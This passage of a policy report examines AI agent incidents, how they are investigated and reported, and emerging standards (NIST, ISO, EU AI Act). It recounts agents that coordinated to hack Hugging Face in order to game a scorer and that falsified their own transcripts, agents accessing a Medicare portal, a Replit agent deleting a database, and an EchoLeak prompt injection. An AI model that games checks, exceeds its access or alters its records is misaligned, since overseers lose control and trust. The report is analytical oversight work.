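The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They asked for more, and OpenAI later supplied almost 1,200, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the message board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The additional data led them to revise their report substantially.

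The report by Wijk and colleagues is good evidence of what the agents did. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, in order to trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way.

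If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI could have responded by hiding the answers better. But an agent with an impossible task would still have a reason to attack the scorer, so OpenAI also needs to remove such tasks or let agents report them as impossible without losing marks.

The report has much less on how the behaviour arose and whether OpenAI has fixed it. The agreed scope excluded the models' training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the planned remedies. The period it covered formally began on 26 June, but almost all the data dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the investigation as covering only 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the May warnings, which matter most for judging the company.

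The evidence was also flawed, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying.

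OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. Wijk and colleagues had quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of the wording.

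A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for investigators to have access like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants investigations to go further by tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

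OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the investigation and for supplying more data when the investigators found gaps. But it could have refused, and a company with more to hide probably would. For the most serious incidents, a law could let investigators set their own scope and demand records, and still let the company keep trade secrets out of the published report.

### The Medicare portal and other incidents in testing

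OpenAI agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI therefore took 44 to 74 days to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

Better monitoring would shorten the time before an incident is discovered, while a legal deadline would mainly shorten the time between discovery and warning the victim. Both delays matter because the victim may need its own records to work out what happened. If a portal's operator keeps access logs for 90 days, a warning that arrives 84 days after the incident leaves six days to save the relevant logs.

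Government agencies can also be slow to report incidents. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports on an audit of Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. Of the 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, it reported 117 at least 50 days after learning of them.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also had incidents during testing. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

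### Finding the causes of an incident

A report that an agent "went rogue" doesn't tell an engineer what to change. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from the study of human error to sort causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffold.
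- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden commands.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly.

The term "cognitive" doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person. It helps investigators describe where the agent's work went wrong.

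Investigators need different records to test each explanation. Activity logs should contain every input and output of the model and its scaffold, with times. System documentation should state the exact version, explain how the developer trained it and list recent changes. Tool records should cover what each tool could do, what the agent requested and what the tool returned, including errors. Ezell and colleagues would put versions, tool descriptions and edited logs in the incident report, and have the developer keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request.

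The framework fits the Hugging Face case well. Most of the evidence in this table comes from OpenAI's own analysis.

| Group | Contributing factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded some complicated forms of cheating | Records of training runs |
| System | Training agents to cooperate on some tasks probably led them to cooperate where they should not | Messages between agents during training |
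| Contextual | Many test tasks seemed impossible | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
| Contextual | Other agents' messages suggested new goals | The message board |
| Cognitive | Agents misjudged how the scorer worked | Their reasoning, compared with the scorer's code |
| Cognitive | Agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but joined it | Their reasoning and actions |

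The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which is strong evidence that the unsolved tasks contributed to the attack. The reasoning text is weaker evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues warn, what a model writes doesn't always match how it reaches its decisions.

The table has no obvious place for the most important human failure. OpenAI staff saw the warning signs, but the people who could have stopped the tests didn't understand those signs. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as an example has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation. An investigation of agents needs those levels too, or investigators may blame the model for a problem that managers could have prevented.

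### What to record when someone has taken over an agent

An attacker may leave traces that an ordinary incident report would miss. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on the views of 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Suppose an attacker sends an online shop an email with hidden instructions, and the shop's refund agent saves a false note that a certain customer never needs to return goods. Months later, the agent pays that customer. Four kinds of information would help to explain the payment:

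| Field | What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory | When the false note appeared and where it came from |
| Delegation | Who started the task, each handoff between agents, and whose permissions they used | Whether the request came from an employee, another agent or the attacker |
| Autonomy | What the agent could do alone by design, and what it did alone this time | Whether an employee approved the payment |
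| Tools | Which tools the agent had, which it used, and their exact inputs and outputs | Whether the payment system failed or followed the agent's request |

Recording both an agent's intended and actual autonomy is especially useful. Lemkin thought Replit's agent needed his approval to change anything, but it could make changes without it.

With this kind of attack, the evidence may be deleted before the harm occurs. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. If the attacker planted the note in January and the payment went out in August, the shop could have lawfully deleted the evidence by then. An attacker may also get the agent to alter its own logs. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case show that this is a real risk, so the agent should not have access to the only copy of its records.

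The list is preliminary, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be compulsory. A small shop couldn't fill in all the fields for every wrong refund. It makes more sense for the supplier's software to collect the information automatically and for someone to write a full report only after a serious incident.

### Who already has to report

Four sets of rules in the EU and the United States cover serious AI incidents:

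| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Ordinary agent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Only if the system is high-risk and the harm is serious |
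| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that sign the code and provide the most advanced models | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Harm from a catastrophic risk, certain deaths or injuries, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public-safety authority for the 24-hour notice | No |
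| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similarly large models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |

According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU amended the act in 2026 and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It is unclear how much the reporting duty can achieve before those requirements apply. The code of practice is voluntary, although the act obliges providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027.

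None of these rules would clearly have covered the Replit deletion. Replit's agent was not an obvious high-risk system, and the damage was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Even the Hugging Face break-in may fall outside California's law. Nobody died or was hurt, so the law would apply only if the agents' attempts to falsify their records counted as deceiving OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Lawyers could argue either side, especially since the agents were apparently trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than a person. The break-in more closely matches the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

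The reporting duty in Article 73 also depends on harm. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, a provider doesn't have to report that an attacker has taken over an agent if the attack hasn't yet caused serious damage. Engineers therefore lose the chance to learn from the failure before anyone gets hurt.

All four deadlines also depend on what the company knows. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have met it only if it had discovered the access on or after 26 August. The limit would not have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI hadn't noticed the access. These rules also generally don't require a company to warn the victim directly, so each authority would have to pass the warning on.

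### Would reporting expose companies to lawsuits?

If a company promptly describes its mistakes, its account may be used as evidence in lawsuits against it. Its lawyers will therefore prefer a short, vague report, which is useless to engineers.

Aviation gives limited immunity to pilots who report errors, but AI companies shouldn't get the same protection. A pilot who reports an error gives up some privacy and gains little money from the flight, while an AI company profits from its agent and decides how much to spend on safety. Rogers found that some medical devices became safer after their makers lost a legal defence, which is a reason not to shield companies too broadly.

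To encourage candour, a law could protect employees who report honest mistakes from dismissal and penalties. It could also stop plaintiffs from using a company's incident report as proof of fault, while still letting them obtain the underlying logs and sue for their losses. Fines might be lower for companies that report on time and higher for those that hide incidents.

### Can companies share logs without leaking secrets?

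Agents' logs may contain customers' messages, passwords and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker might cause an incident just to force a company to reveal confidential information in its report. Publishing only totals doesn't fully solve this, because someone could combine them with other public facts to identify a competitor's incident.

Most of the danger comes from treating the log and the report as the same document. The company can keep complete logs under tight control, give investigators what they need, and publish a report that uses broad categories instead of detailed descriptions. For example, "Retail agent made unauthorised payments after reading a malicious email" would warn other shops without naming the company or its customers. Very rare incidents are harder to disguise, so an investigator may have to delay or shorten the public report on them.

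Privacy also limits how long companies should keep logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period, extended for risky uses or when someone opens an investigation. If a company deleted its logs after 30 days, a Medicare-style delay would mean the evidence was gone before anyone knew to look for it. Companies should therefore keep logs much longer for agents with access to government systems or bank accounts than for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

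### Avoiding a flood of trivial reports

Suppose 1,000 shops each have a refund agent that makes 100 wrong refunds a month. If every error required a report, the authority would receive 100,000 reports a month. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 150 people, and a report of a new and dangerous failure could easily be overlooked.

Companies should report small errors as monthly totals and severe ones individually. They can keep the details of small errors in their own failure reporting, analysis, and corrective action systems (FRACAS).

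Near misses need a narrow definition too. The refund gate described earlier blocks 288 requests a month, and each block might count as a near miss. A better rule would cover only events in which a single remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented severe harm. It would include an agent's attempt to erase a live database that failed only because an engineer happened to be watching, but not a blocked $20 refund. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had good reason to report the agents' activity in May, because the agents had already escaped restrictions meant to contain them.

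Near-miss reporting could start as a voluntary scheme like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by a body with no power to punish. Companies might still stay silent to protect their reputations, but their employees could also file reports.

### Why the number of incidents says little about risk

Several public databases already collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw largely on news articles, so they cover failures that journalists hear about and find interesting. If an AI agent deletes a well-known investor's database, the incident is much more likely to appear than the same loss at a small accounting firm.

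News reports also rarely explain causes. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers use a hidden instruction in an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the instruction for a user's request or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Those errors may need different fixes, and investigators would need the logs to tell which one occurred. Databases can also group unlike events. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving car, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A database with broad categories could record both as the same kind of accident.

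The biggest gap is in data on exposure, meaning how many tasks agents do. If the number of recorded incidents triples in a year while agents do five times as many tasks, the recorded rate has fallen by 40%. The true rate may be different, because the share of incidents that people report can also change. If people reported 10% of incidents in the first year and 30% in the second, the true number didn't change, and the true rate fell by 80%. It is just as easy to underestimate the danger, because the recorded count can stay steady while incidents increase if companies have become better at keeping failures quiet.

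Incident databases are still useful without exposure data. A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible, and several similar cases can help engineers decide what to test. But the totals are not a sound basis for judging whether agents are getting safer or which supplier is best.

Companies could fix much of this by reporting how many tasks their agents completed, grouped by the permissions involved. They may regard exact figures as confidential, but even a range such as one to ten million tasks a month would help. Self-driving-car companies in California have already reported their mileage, but none of the four sets of AI rules requires a similar measure of use.

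## Standards being written for agents

Standards could set requirements for agents before they fail, whereas reporting rules apply afterwards. Official bodies in several countries published work on agents in 2026, most of it on how agents prove their identity, connect to other software and resist attack. None of the main documents sets a maximum failure rate.

A standard for agents can do one of several jobs. For an online shop's refund agent, they might look like this:

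- An interoperability standard lets products from different companies work together. The agent and the payment system would use the same format for a payment request.
- A security standard limits misuse and unauthorised access. The agent would have its own login, which allows it to pay refunds but not to change prices.
- A management standard covers how the company runs its work. The shop would make someone responsible for the agent and review its risks every year.
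- A performance standard states how well the agent must work and how to measure it. The agent would have to make a wrong payment in fewer than one in 1,000 requests.

An agent could meet the first three standards and still regularly pay the wrong customers.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme for agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars:

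1. Help industry develop standards for agents, and support American leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Support open-source protocols that let agents work with other software.
3. Carry out research on agents' security and identity.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the output of its first pillar as "voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standardization", and NIST does not plan to write binding rules. It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what holds back adoption in particular sectors, including finance.

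NIST warned in the launch announcement that companies may be slow to adopt agents if they lack confidence in the agents' reliability. Yet no pillar is devoted to measuring how often agents fail, and the evaluations NIST promised under the third pillar concern security.

### What the Princeton researchers told NIST

CAISI had already asked the public for advice in January, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reported that CAISI asked about threats to agents, good security practice, ways to assess an agent's security, and ways to monitor or restrict the systems around it. The request covered attacks, backdoors hidden in models, and harm from models that nobody has tampered with.

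Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that unreliable behaviour is itself a security vulnerability. Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues expected most replies to the request to concentrate on attacks and backdoors, so they wrote about agents that fail without an attacker. If an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two, it is enforcing the airline's policy at random. The researchers also mention New York City's official chatbot, which gave different, incorrect answers to ten journalists who had asked the same question.

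They repeat their proposal that agents should reach minimum reliability scores before leaving testing, and add that the minimum should depend on the job. A chatbot that handles payments would need higher consistency and safety scores than an internal research assistant. Companies would retest agents regularly, and NIST would standardise the test methods and check the benchmarks for errors.

The researchers expect agents that work autonomously in critical infrastructure to need "three to five 'nines'" of reliability, meaning 99.9% to 99.999%, and say no current agent comes close. By the rule of three, confirming the lower figure takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and confirming the higher one takes about 300,000. The five runs per task that they recommend can reveal inconsistency, but a test on that scale could not confirm either figure.

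Their argument is strongest for failures that destroy or expose data. A deleted database is just as unavailable to its owner whether an intruder or the company's own agent deleted it. The word "security" fits less well when an agent refuses a valid refund, because the customer has lost money but nobody has gained improper access. Treating all unreliability as a security matter could also give the work to specialists who look for intruders and have little experience measuring ordinary error rates. The researchers acknowledge that existing cybersecurity frameworks don't fully cover such failures.

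*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents create new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents also broadly agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government to publish practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

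The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, urged NIST not to start from scratch. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the coalition called agentic AI an evolution rather than a new paradigm and wanted new work to cover only what makes agents different. The Princeton proposal is compatible with that position, because ordinary access controls were not designed for software that may decide the same case differently on each run.

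### Identity and permissions

NIST's work on identity has progressed furthest. In February, NIST published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST followed it on 27 October with ten principles, published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

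Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever started it. Its access is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. A person becomes involved when the stakes are higher. The system that authorizes actions is separate from the model that proposes them, as in an action gate. The agent's actions go into a record it cannot alter.

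Some of these measures would have helped in earlier accidents. Amazon's coding agent had the same permissions as the engineers who used it when it deleted a live environment, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts. But identity controls don't make an agent's decisions correct. A refund agent with its own login can still make wrong payments within its limit, though the shop will have a trustworthy record of them.

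The principles are a starting point, not yet a specification that a company can comply with. According to Biometric Update, NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten. NIST plans to try the principles with commercial products and then publish a practice guide with worked examples.

More detailed security requirements are further behind. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an "overlay" selects and adapts those controls for one type of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans in 2025 that included overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. By 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both as proposals and offered a draft outline only for predictive AI. The wording of the title follows an executive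 order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives developers ten voluntary practices for containing and reporting incidents in which agents exceed their instructions during training and testing. For incidents in ordinary use, NIST is considering adding a section on misuse and malfunction to its general incident guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That section would be more relevant to reliability, since most accidental agent failures don't involve a cyberattack.

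### How NIST would evaluate agents

Two of NIST's drafts concern measurement. One is *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks and aims to make the results valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST asked for comments on it by 31 March. In a separate reply, the Princeton University researchers asked NIST to make reliability a main objective of evaluation alongside accuracy.

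The other draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is broader. It appeared in August, and comments closed on 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts with its own objectives and follows four stages to design an assessment, which the draft calls a TEVV-Athlon. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the qualities the organisation wants to measure.

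For example, a shop might collect data on payment accuracy by using 3,000 simulated refund requests as an event and a program that compares each payment with the correct amount as a tool. A hospital could design different events for an agent that schedules operations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests.

The flexibility makes sense because agents do different jobs, but it means the framework can't serve as a performance standard by itself. If one supplier tests its agent on simple refunds and another tests on disputed ones, a buyer can't compare their results. An industry could solve this by agreeing on one TEVV-Athlon for all refund agents, with the same events and a published pass mark.

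NIST is also developing tools to check agents' work. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes "probes" that use a language model to compare each claim an agent makes with a trusted set of documents. They check whether the source supports the claim, whether the agent has left out part of the source's message, and whether the evidence is strong enough. The results go into an audit trail. The probes are research, not a standard, and they depend on the documents being correct. If the trusted documents had included the outdated wiki page that misled an Amazon engineer, the probes could have confirmed that the source supported the bad advice.

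### International standards and Singapore's framework

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published general AI standards that companies can apply to agents. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its systems and correct problems, but the organisation chooses its own objectives. A shop that tolerates wrong payments in 5% of requests could therefore meet the standard if it justifies the figure and follows its procedures.

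ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, is closer to the problems agents cause. It covers controllability, which is whether a person or another system can observce what an automated AI system is doing and take over from it. For a refund agent, engineers might test whether an employee can stop it halfway through a batch and see which payments have gone out. ISO/IEC 42105, still in development in 2025, offers guidance on human oversight. Because guidance only recommends measures, it doesn't specify how many errors a human reviewer must catch.

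The IEEE, an engineering association, has a series of standards, numbered from 7000, that turn ethical principles into engineering practices. These standards predate most current agents. In a 2026 keynote on NIST's AI programmes, Schlenoff warned that governance methods designed for predictive AI are "brittle" when applied to agents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Organisations that follow it are expected to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. These steps are sensible, but each organisation has to decide for itself how reliable an agent needs to be.

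### How European standards get legal force

A standard can have much more influence in the European Union, where the AI Act links it to legal duties. The European Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the act's requirements on high-risk AI. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

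Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can meet the act's requirements in another way, but then has to show that its method is good enough. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance. If no standard exists, it also has to interpret the law itself.

CEN and CENELEC missed an August 2025 deadline for the standards, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), only one of the main drafts, on quality management, had by early 2026 completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The others, on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias, were still working drafts. CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry, and aimed to finish by the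 end of 2026.

Because of the delay, the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. If the standards are ready at the end of 2026, a company that makes recruitment agents will have about eleven months to apply them before the requirements take effect in December 2027.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout a system's life. Providers must also state their systems' accuracy in the instructions. This is close to the Princeton researchers' idea of reliability, but the act sets no failure rate, so somebody still has to decide what "appropriate" means for each use.

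Most of the completed work falls under security and management:

| Kind | Document | Written for agents? | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | Industry protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools | Yes | In use |
| Security | NIST's ten identity principles | Yes | Published, with a practice guide to follow |
| Security | NIST's control overlays for agents | Yes | Planned |
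| Management | ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Final |
| Management | Singapore's framework | Yes | Published, voluntary |
| Measuring performance | NIST's benchmark practices and TEVV-Athlon | Partly | Released as drafts |
| Required performance | No official standard with a maximum failure rate | – | – |

Private organisations have also written standards, such as AIUC-1, which companies use to certify agents.

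### How well the AI Act fits agents

The AI Act doesn't define "agent". Nannini and colleagues consider the omission deliberate, because the legislators wanted a definition of AI that would survive changes in technology. The act clearly covers agents, since it applies to systems that work with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

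An agent's legal duties depend mainly on its job. A recruitment agent that ranks applicants is high-risk, as is a finance agent that assesses people's creditworthiness. A customer-service agent that pays refunds generally only has to meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are dealing with AI. A coding agent usually has the same duties, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may apply if its code goes into a product.

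These categories protect people from unfair decisions about jobs and loans better than they protect companies and customers from an agent's mistakes. The harmonised standards would probably not apply to Replit's coding agent, for example, even after CEN and CENELEC finish them.

Where the standards apply, they should cover some of the relevant questions. Nannini and colleagues expect the risk-management standard to require companies to consider how autonomous and adaptable a system is. They expect the cybersecurity standard to address where to enforce an agent's permissions, which they argue must be outside the model. Most of the drafts are confidential, so these predictions are based partly on what the act requires rather than on published text. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report by The Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully cover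 agents' risks. The EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

### Can an agent that changes in use comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the act's essential requirements. Drift means that an agent's behaviour changes while it is in use. Combined with the act's own definitions, the argument runs as follows:

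1. A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.
2. An agent's behaviour can change without a new release, for example because it has saved new information in its memory.
3. If the provider can't trace the change, it can't tell whether the agent has adapted as planned or undergone a substantial modification.
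4. The provider therefore can't show that its original assessment still applies.

Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which applicants managers have hired. At its first assessment, it shortlists 20% of the women and 20% of the men in a fixed set of invented applications. Six months later, it shortlists 14% of the women and 22% of the men in the same set. If the provider has kept dated copies of the agent's memory, it can repeat the test with each copy to find out which notes caused the difference. If it has kept only the latest version, it may never learn when or why the agent changed.

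A contrary reading is that the act lets an agent keep learning within limits its provider set in advance. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical devices. The recruitment provider could state that the agent will learn which skills each employer values, and that the gap between men and women on the test set must stay below three percentage points. The agent could then continue to learn while it stayed within that limit, but an eight-point gap would violate the plan.

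Another reply is that not all variation is drift, because a model that gives different answers on different runs may be exactly the system the provider assessed. Its inconsistency could still breach the accuracy requirement, but it doesn't mean that the system has been modified.

The act's logging rules also require traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Providers have to guess what that means until a regulator or court decides. A lenient regulator could accept complete records of what an agent read, kept in memory and did, even if nobody can explain how the model reached a decision. A stricter one might want evidence of why the agent's behaviour changed, which is much harder to provide for a neural network.

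The conclusion is therefore persuasive but narrow. It rules out high-risk agents whose changes nobody can follow, but it doesn't show that high-risk agents as a group are unlawful. It also gives providers a strong reason to keep versions of an agent's memory and test it regularly. The postponement gives them until at least December 2027 to build the necessary records.

### Who decides what the standards require

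Just Security argues that AI companies are already setting the standards for their own products. When a law requires "appropriate" accuracy and no official body explains what that means, each provider has to choose a figure and document it. If the system later harms someone, a court may have little besides that documented figure to judge the system by.

This makes it tempting to choose the target after seeing the result. A shop whose refund agent makes errors in 1.6% of cases might declare anything below 2% acceptable, but that standard would only describe the agent it already has.

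In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag claims for possible fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Just Security points out that no published standard set a limit on false accusations, so no external check forced the authority to stop before the harm grew.

American employment law offers a better precedent. It bans hiring practices that create unjustified disparities between groups, but doesn't define a disparity. Under guidelines issued in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.7 and the employer may have to justify the test. The agencies wrote the rule for paper tests, and Just Security notes that they have produced nothing equivalent for machine learning. But the rule shows that officials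 can set a usable limit on results without specifying how a product works.

Just Security proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. NIST's identity principles nearly pass. An inspector can check whether an agent has its own login and whether it can alter its logs, although people could disagree about what counts as "minimal" access. ISO/IEC 42001 and TEVV-Athlon do worse as measures of performance because the organisation chooses the objectives.

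Companies need to help write standards because they know most about how their agents fail. Their involvement becomes a problem when nobody else has the time or expertise to challenge them. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised financial institutions that engaging with NIST early may let them help shape standards before those standards influence procurement and supervision. A large bank can act on that advice more easily than a consumer group or a small shop can. Just Security adds that standards bodies often lack money and that industry members have reasons to keep requirements loose.

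Just Security's main remedy is to have lawyers and engineers draft rules together, because few people understand both fields well. Lawyers tend to ask who is responsible and how a person can appeal, while engineers ask how a system fails and how to test it. Joint drafting would give standards bodies clearer instructions, but Just Security concedes that it wouldn't remove companies' incentive to weaken them. Paying independent experts and representatives of affected customers to attend the meetings would address that incentive more directly.

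Government bodies can also speed up standards work by writing a first draft themselves. NIST began a "zero drafts" project in 2025 to do this for AI and to involve more people, and has published an outline for a draft on testing. This gives people outside the large companies something specific to criticise early.

### One general standard or one for each sector

The Princeton researchers want NIST to produce separate reliability guidance for settings such as healthcare, finance, customer service and software engineering. The limit on wrong doses of medicine shouldn't be the same as the limit on wrong answers about hotel bookings. Experts in each sector also know which errors matter. A bank may care most about payments to the wrong account, and a hospital about missed allergies.

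Separate standards for each sector have disadvantages too. A single agent might read a patient's message, book an appointment and charge a credit card, so its provider could face several definitions of failure for one task. Nannini and colleagues already count eight sets of EU laws that agent providers may have to consider alongside the AI Act, and each new sector standard would add to their compliance costs.

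Industrial safety deals with this by combining the two approaches. The general standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For protective functions that operate only occasionally, the lowest level requires fewer than one failure in 10 demands, and the highest requires fewer than one in 10,000. Engineers choose the level according to how much risk the function has to reduce. Other standards adapt the general approach to particular industries. For example, ISO 26262 covers cars, and IEC 61511 covers chemical plants and other process industries. The Princeton researchers suggest the safety integrity levels as a model for agents.

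A general standard for agents could define what counts as a failure, how to grade its severity, how to sample test tasks and what to report. Sector standards would set the acceptable failure rates. For instance, retailers might accept one wrong payment in 100 from an agent that can refund at most $20, but only one in 1,000 if it can refund up to $500. A hospital might require fewer than one error in 10,000 from an agent that prepares prescriptions, and a separate check on every dose. Suppliers could use the same test method each time, and buyers could compare the results.

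This arrangement also reduces the risk of writing detailed rules too early. Definitions and reporting formats should stay useful when models change, and each sector can revise its limits as it learns more. The arrangement won't help much with general assistants, whose tasks are too varied to sample.

Some agents, such as general coding agents, don't belong to an obvious sector, and no industry body is likely to write a standard for them. The general standard would need to set default limits for these agents based on their permissions, with the strictest requirements for those that can delete live data or move money.

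## Certification, audits and insurance

A shop that wants to buy an AI agent to handle refunds can't easily check whether the agent meets a standard. A certificate lets the shop rely on somebody else's check, so its value depends on who checked, what they examined and how long ago.

### How certification works

The certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI, is a typical example:

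1. The owners of the standard, ISO and the IEC, publish the requirements. They don't certify anyone themselves.
2. An accreditation body confirms that the assessor is competent and impartial. Accredia, an Italian accreditation body, has done this for the inspection company Bureau Veritas, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.
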